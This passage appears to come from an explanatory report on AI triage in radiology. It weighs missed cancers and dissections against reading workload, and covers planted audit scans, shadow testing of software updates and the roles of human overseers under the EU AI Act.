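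A screening programme choosing between the two thresholds should look at the mammograms that fall between them. Moving from the cautious threshold to the higher one would save about 44,000 more readings but lose 111 more cancers that radiologists had caught, or one for every 400 readings saved. Below the cautious threshold, the loss is only one for every 1,400 or so. The higher threshold's average of one in 600 combines both groups, so it understates the rate of lost cancers among the additional readings saved.

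*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. AI could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Like *Triage with AI*, the study applied the software to past examinations, so it could not measure how radiologists would behave when reading only the suspicious ones.

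Ruling out is less suitable for emergency scans. If nobody read the scans that the dissection detector left unflagged, all 4.4 missed dissections in 10,000 scans would go unreported. If a radiologist read them, between 0.4 and 1.0 would go unreported in the earlier examples, depending on whether her errors overlapped with the software's. So a hospital would miss one more dissection for every 2,500 to 2,900 scans it left unread. It would also miss any other findings on those scans, such as tumours and lung clots.

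### Protecting the scans without a flag

If radiologists read every scan, a hospital can protect the unflagged ones from long delays and careless reading. The simplest protection is a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan moves to the front of the queue. In the queue described earlier, unflagged scans wait well under an hour on average at 80% load, so a two-hour limit would affect relatively few of them. At 95% load, their average wait is longer than two hours. The limit would move so many scans to the front that the queue would shift back towards its original order, and flagged patients would lose much of their advantage.

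A maximum wait ensures only that someone opens the scan in time. To find out how well radiologists read unflagged scans, a hospital can insert old scans with a known dissection that the software missed, and count how many the radiologists report. For a rare finding, planting cases is more efficient than having experts re-read a random sample. Evans and colleagues' experiment showed that it is feasible in breast screening.

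Suppose a hospital planted 20 such scans among every 10,000. After 50,000 scans it would have 100 results, enough to tell whether radiologists miss about 10% of unflagged dissections or about 24%. If each planted scan took ten minutes to read, they would add just over three hours of reading per 10,000 scans. The hospital would need a reliable way to withdraw the reports on planted scans before anyone phoned a ward about them.

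Planted cases might also keep radiologists alert by making dissections less rare, but they could lead to more false reports. With 20 planted scans, about one unflagged scan in 400 would show a dissection instead of one in 2,250. If the ideal reader in the earlier model adjusted her standard to match, she would miss about 11% of real unflagged dissections instead of 24%. Per 10,000 scans, she would catch about 0.6 more dissections and make about 140 more false reports. That is roughly 250 more false reports for each extra dissection caught, which does more harm than good if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false report. Planting cases is easier to justify as a way to measure performance than as a way to reduce misses, unless it also makes radiologists search more thoroughly.

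Software updates need a separate check because they can change which patients the software misses. Hospitals could use Penda's method for its comparison group, in which the model analysed visits and recorded warnings that clinicians did not see. A hospital could run a new version of a detector this way for several weeks while radiologists continued to use the old one, then have experts review the scans on which the versions disagreed. This would reveal new misses before they could affect patients, but not cases that both versions missed.

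### Who is responsible for oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between oversight of individual cases and oversight of the system as a whole. In their example of a brain-bleed detector, the radiologist who reads the scan can correct a wrong output, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance. They argue that hospitals must assign these roles explicitly and allow time for them. They propose this framework but do not test whether it prevents errors.

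Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems once it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Under Article 14, overseers should be aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training in AI literacy did not protect physicians from wrong advice in the trial that Amoei and colleagues cite.

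Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer can intervene only if she recognises when to act and has the power to do so. A radiologist has the power to report a dissection that the software missed, but nothing on her screen shows which unflagged scan contains one. An auditor who compares hundreds of cases can recognise that the software often misses short tears, but to act on this she needs the authority to change the threshold, warn colleagues or switch the detector off.
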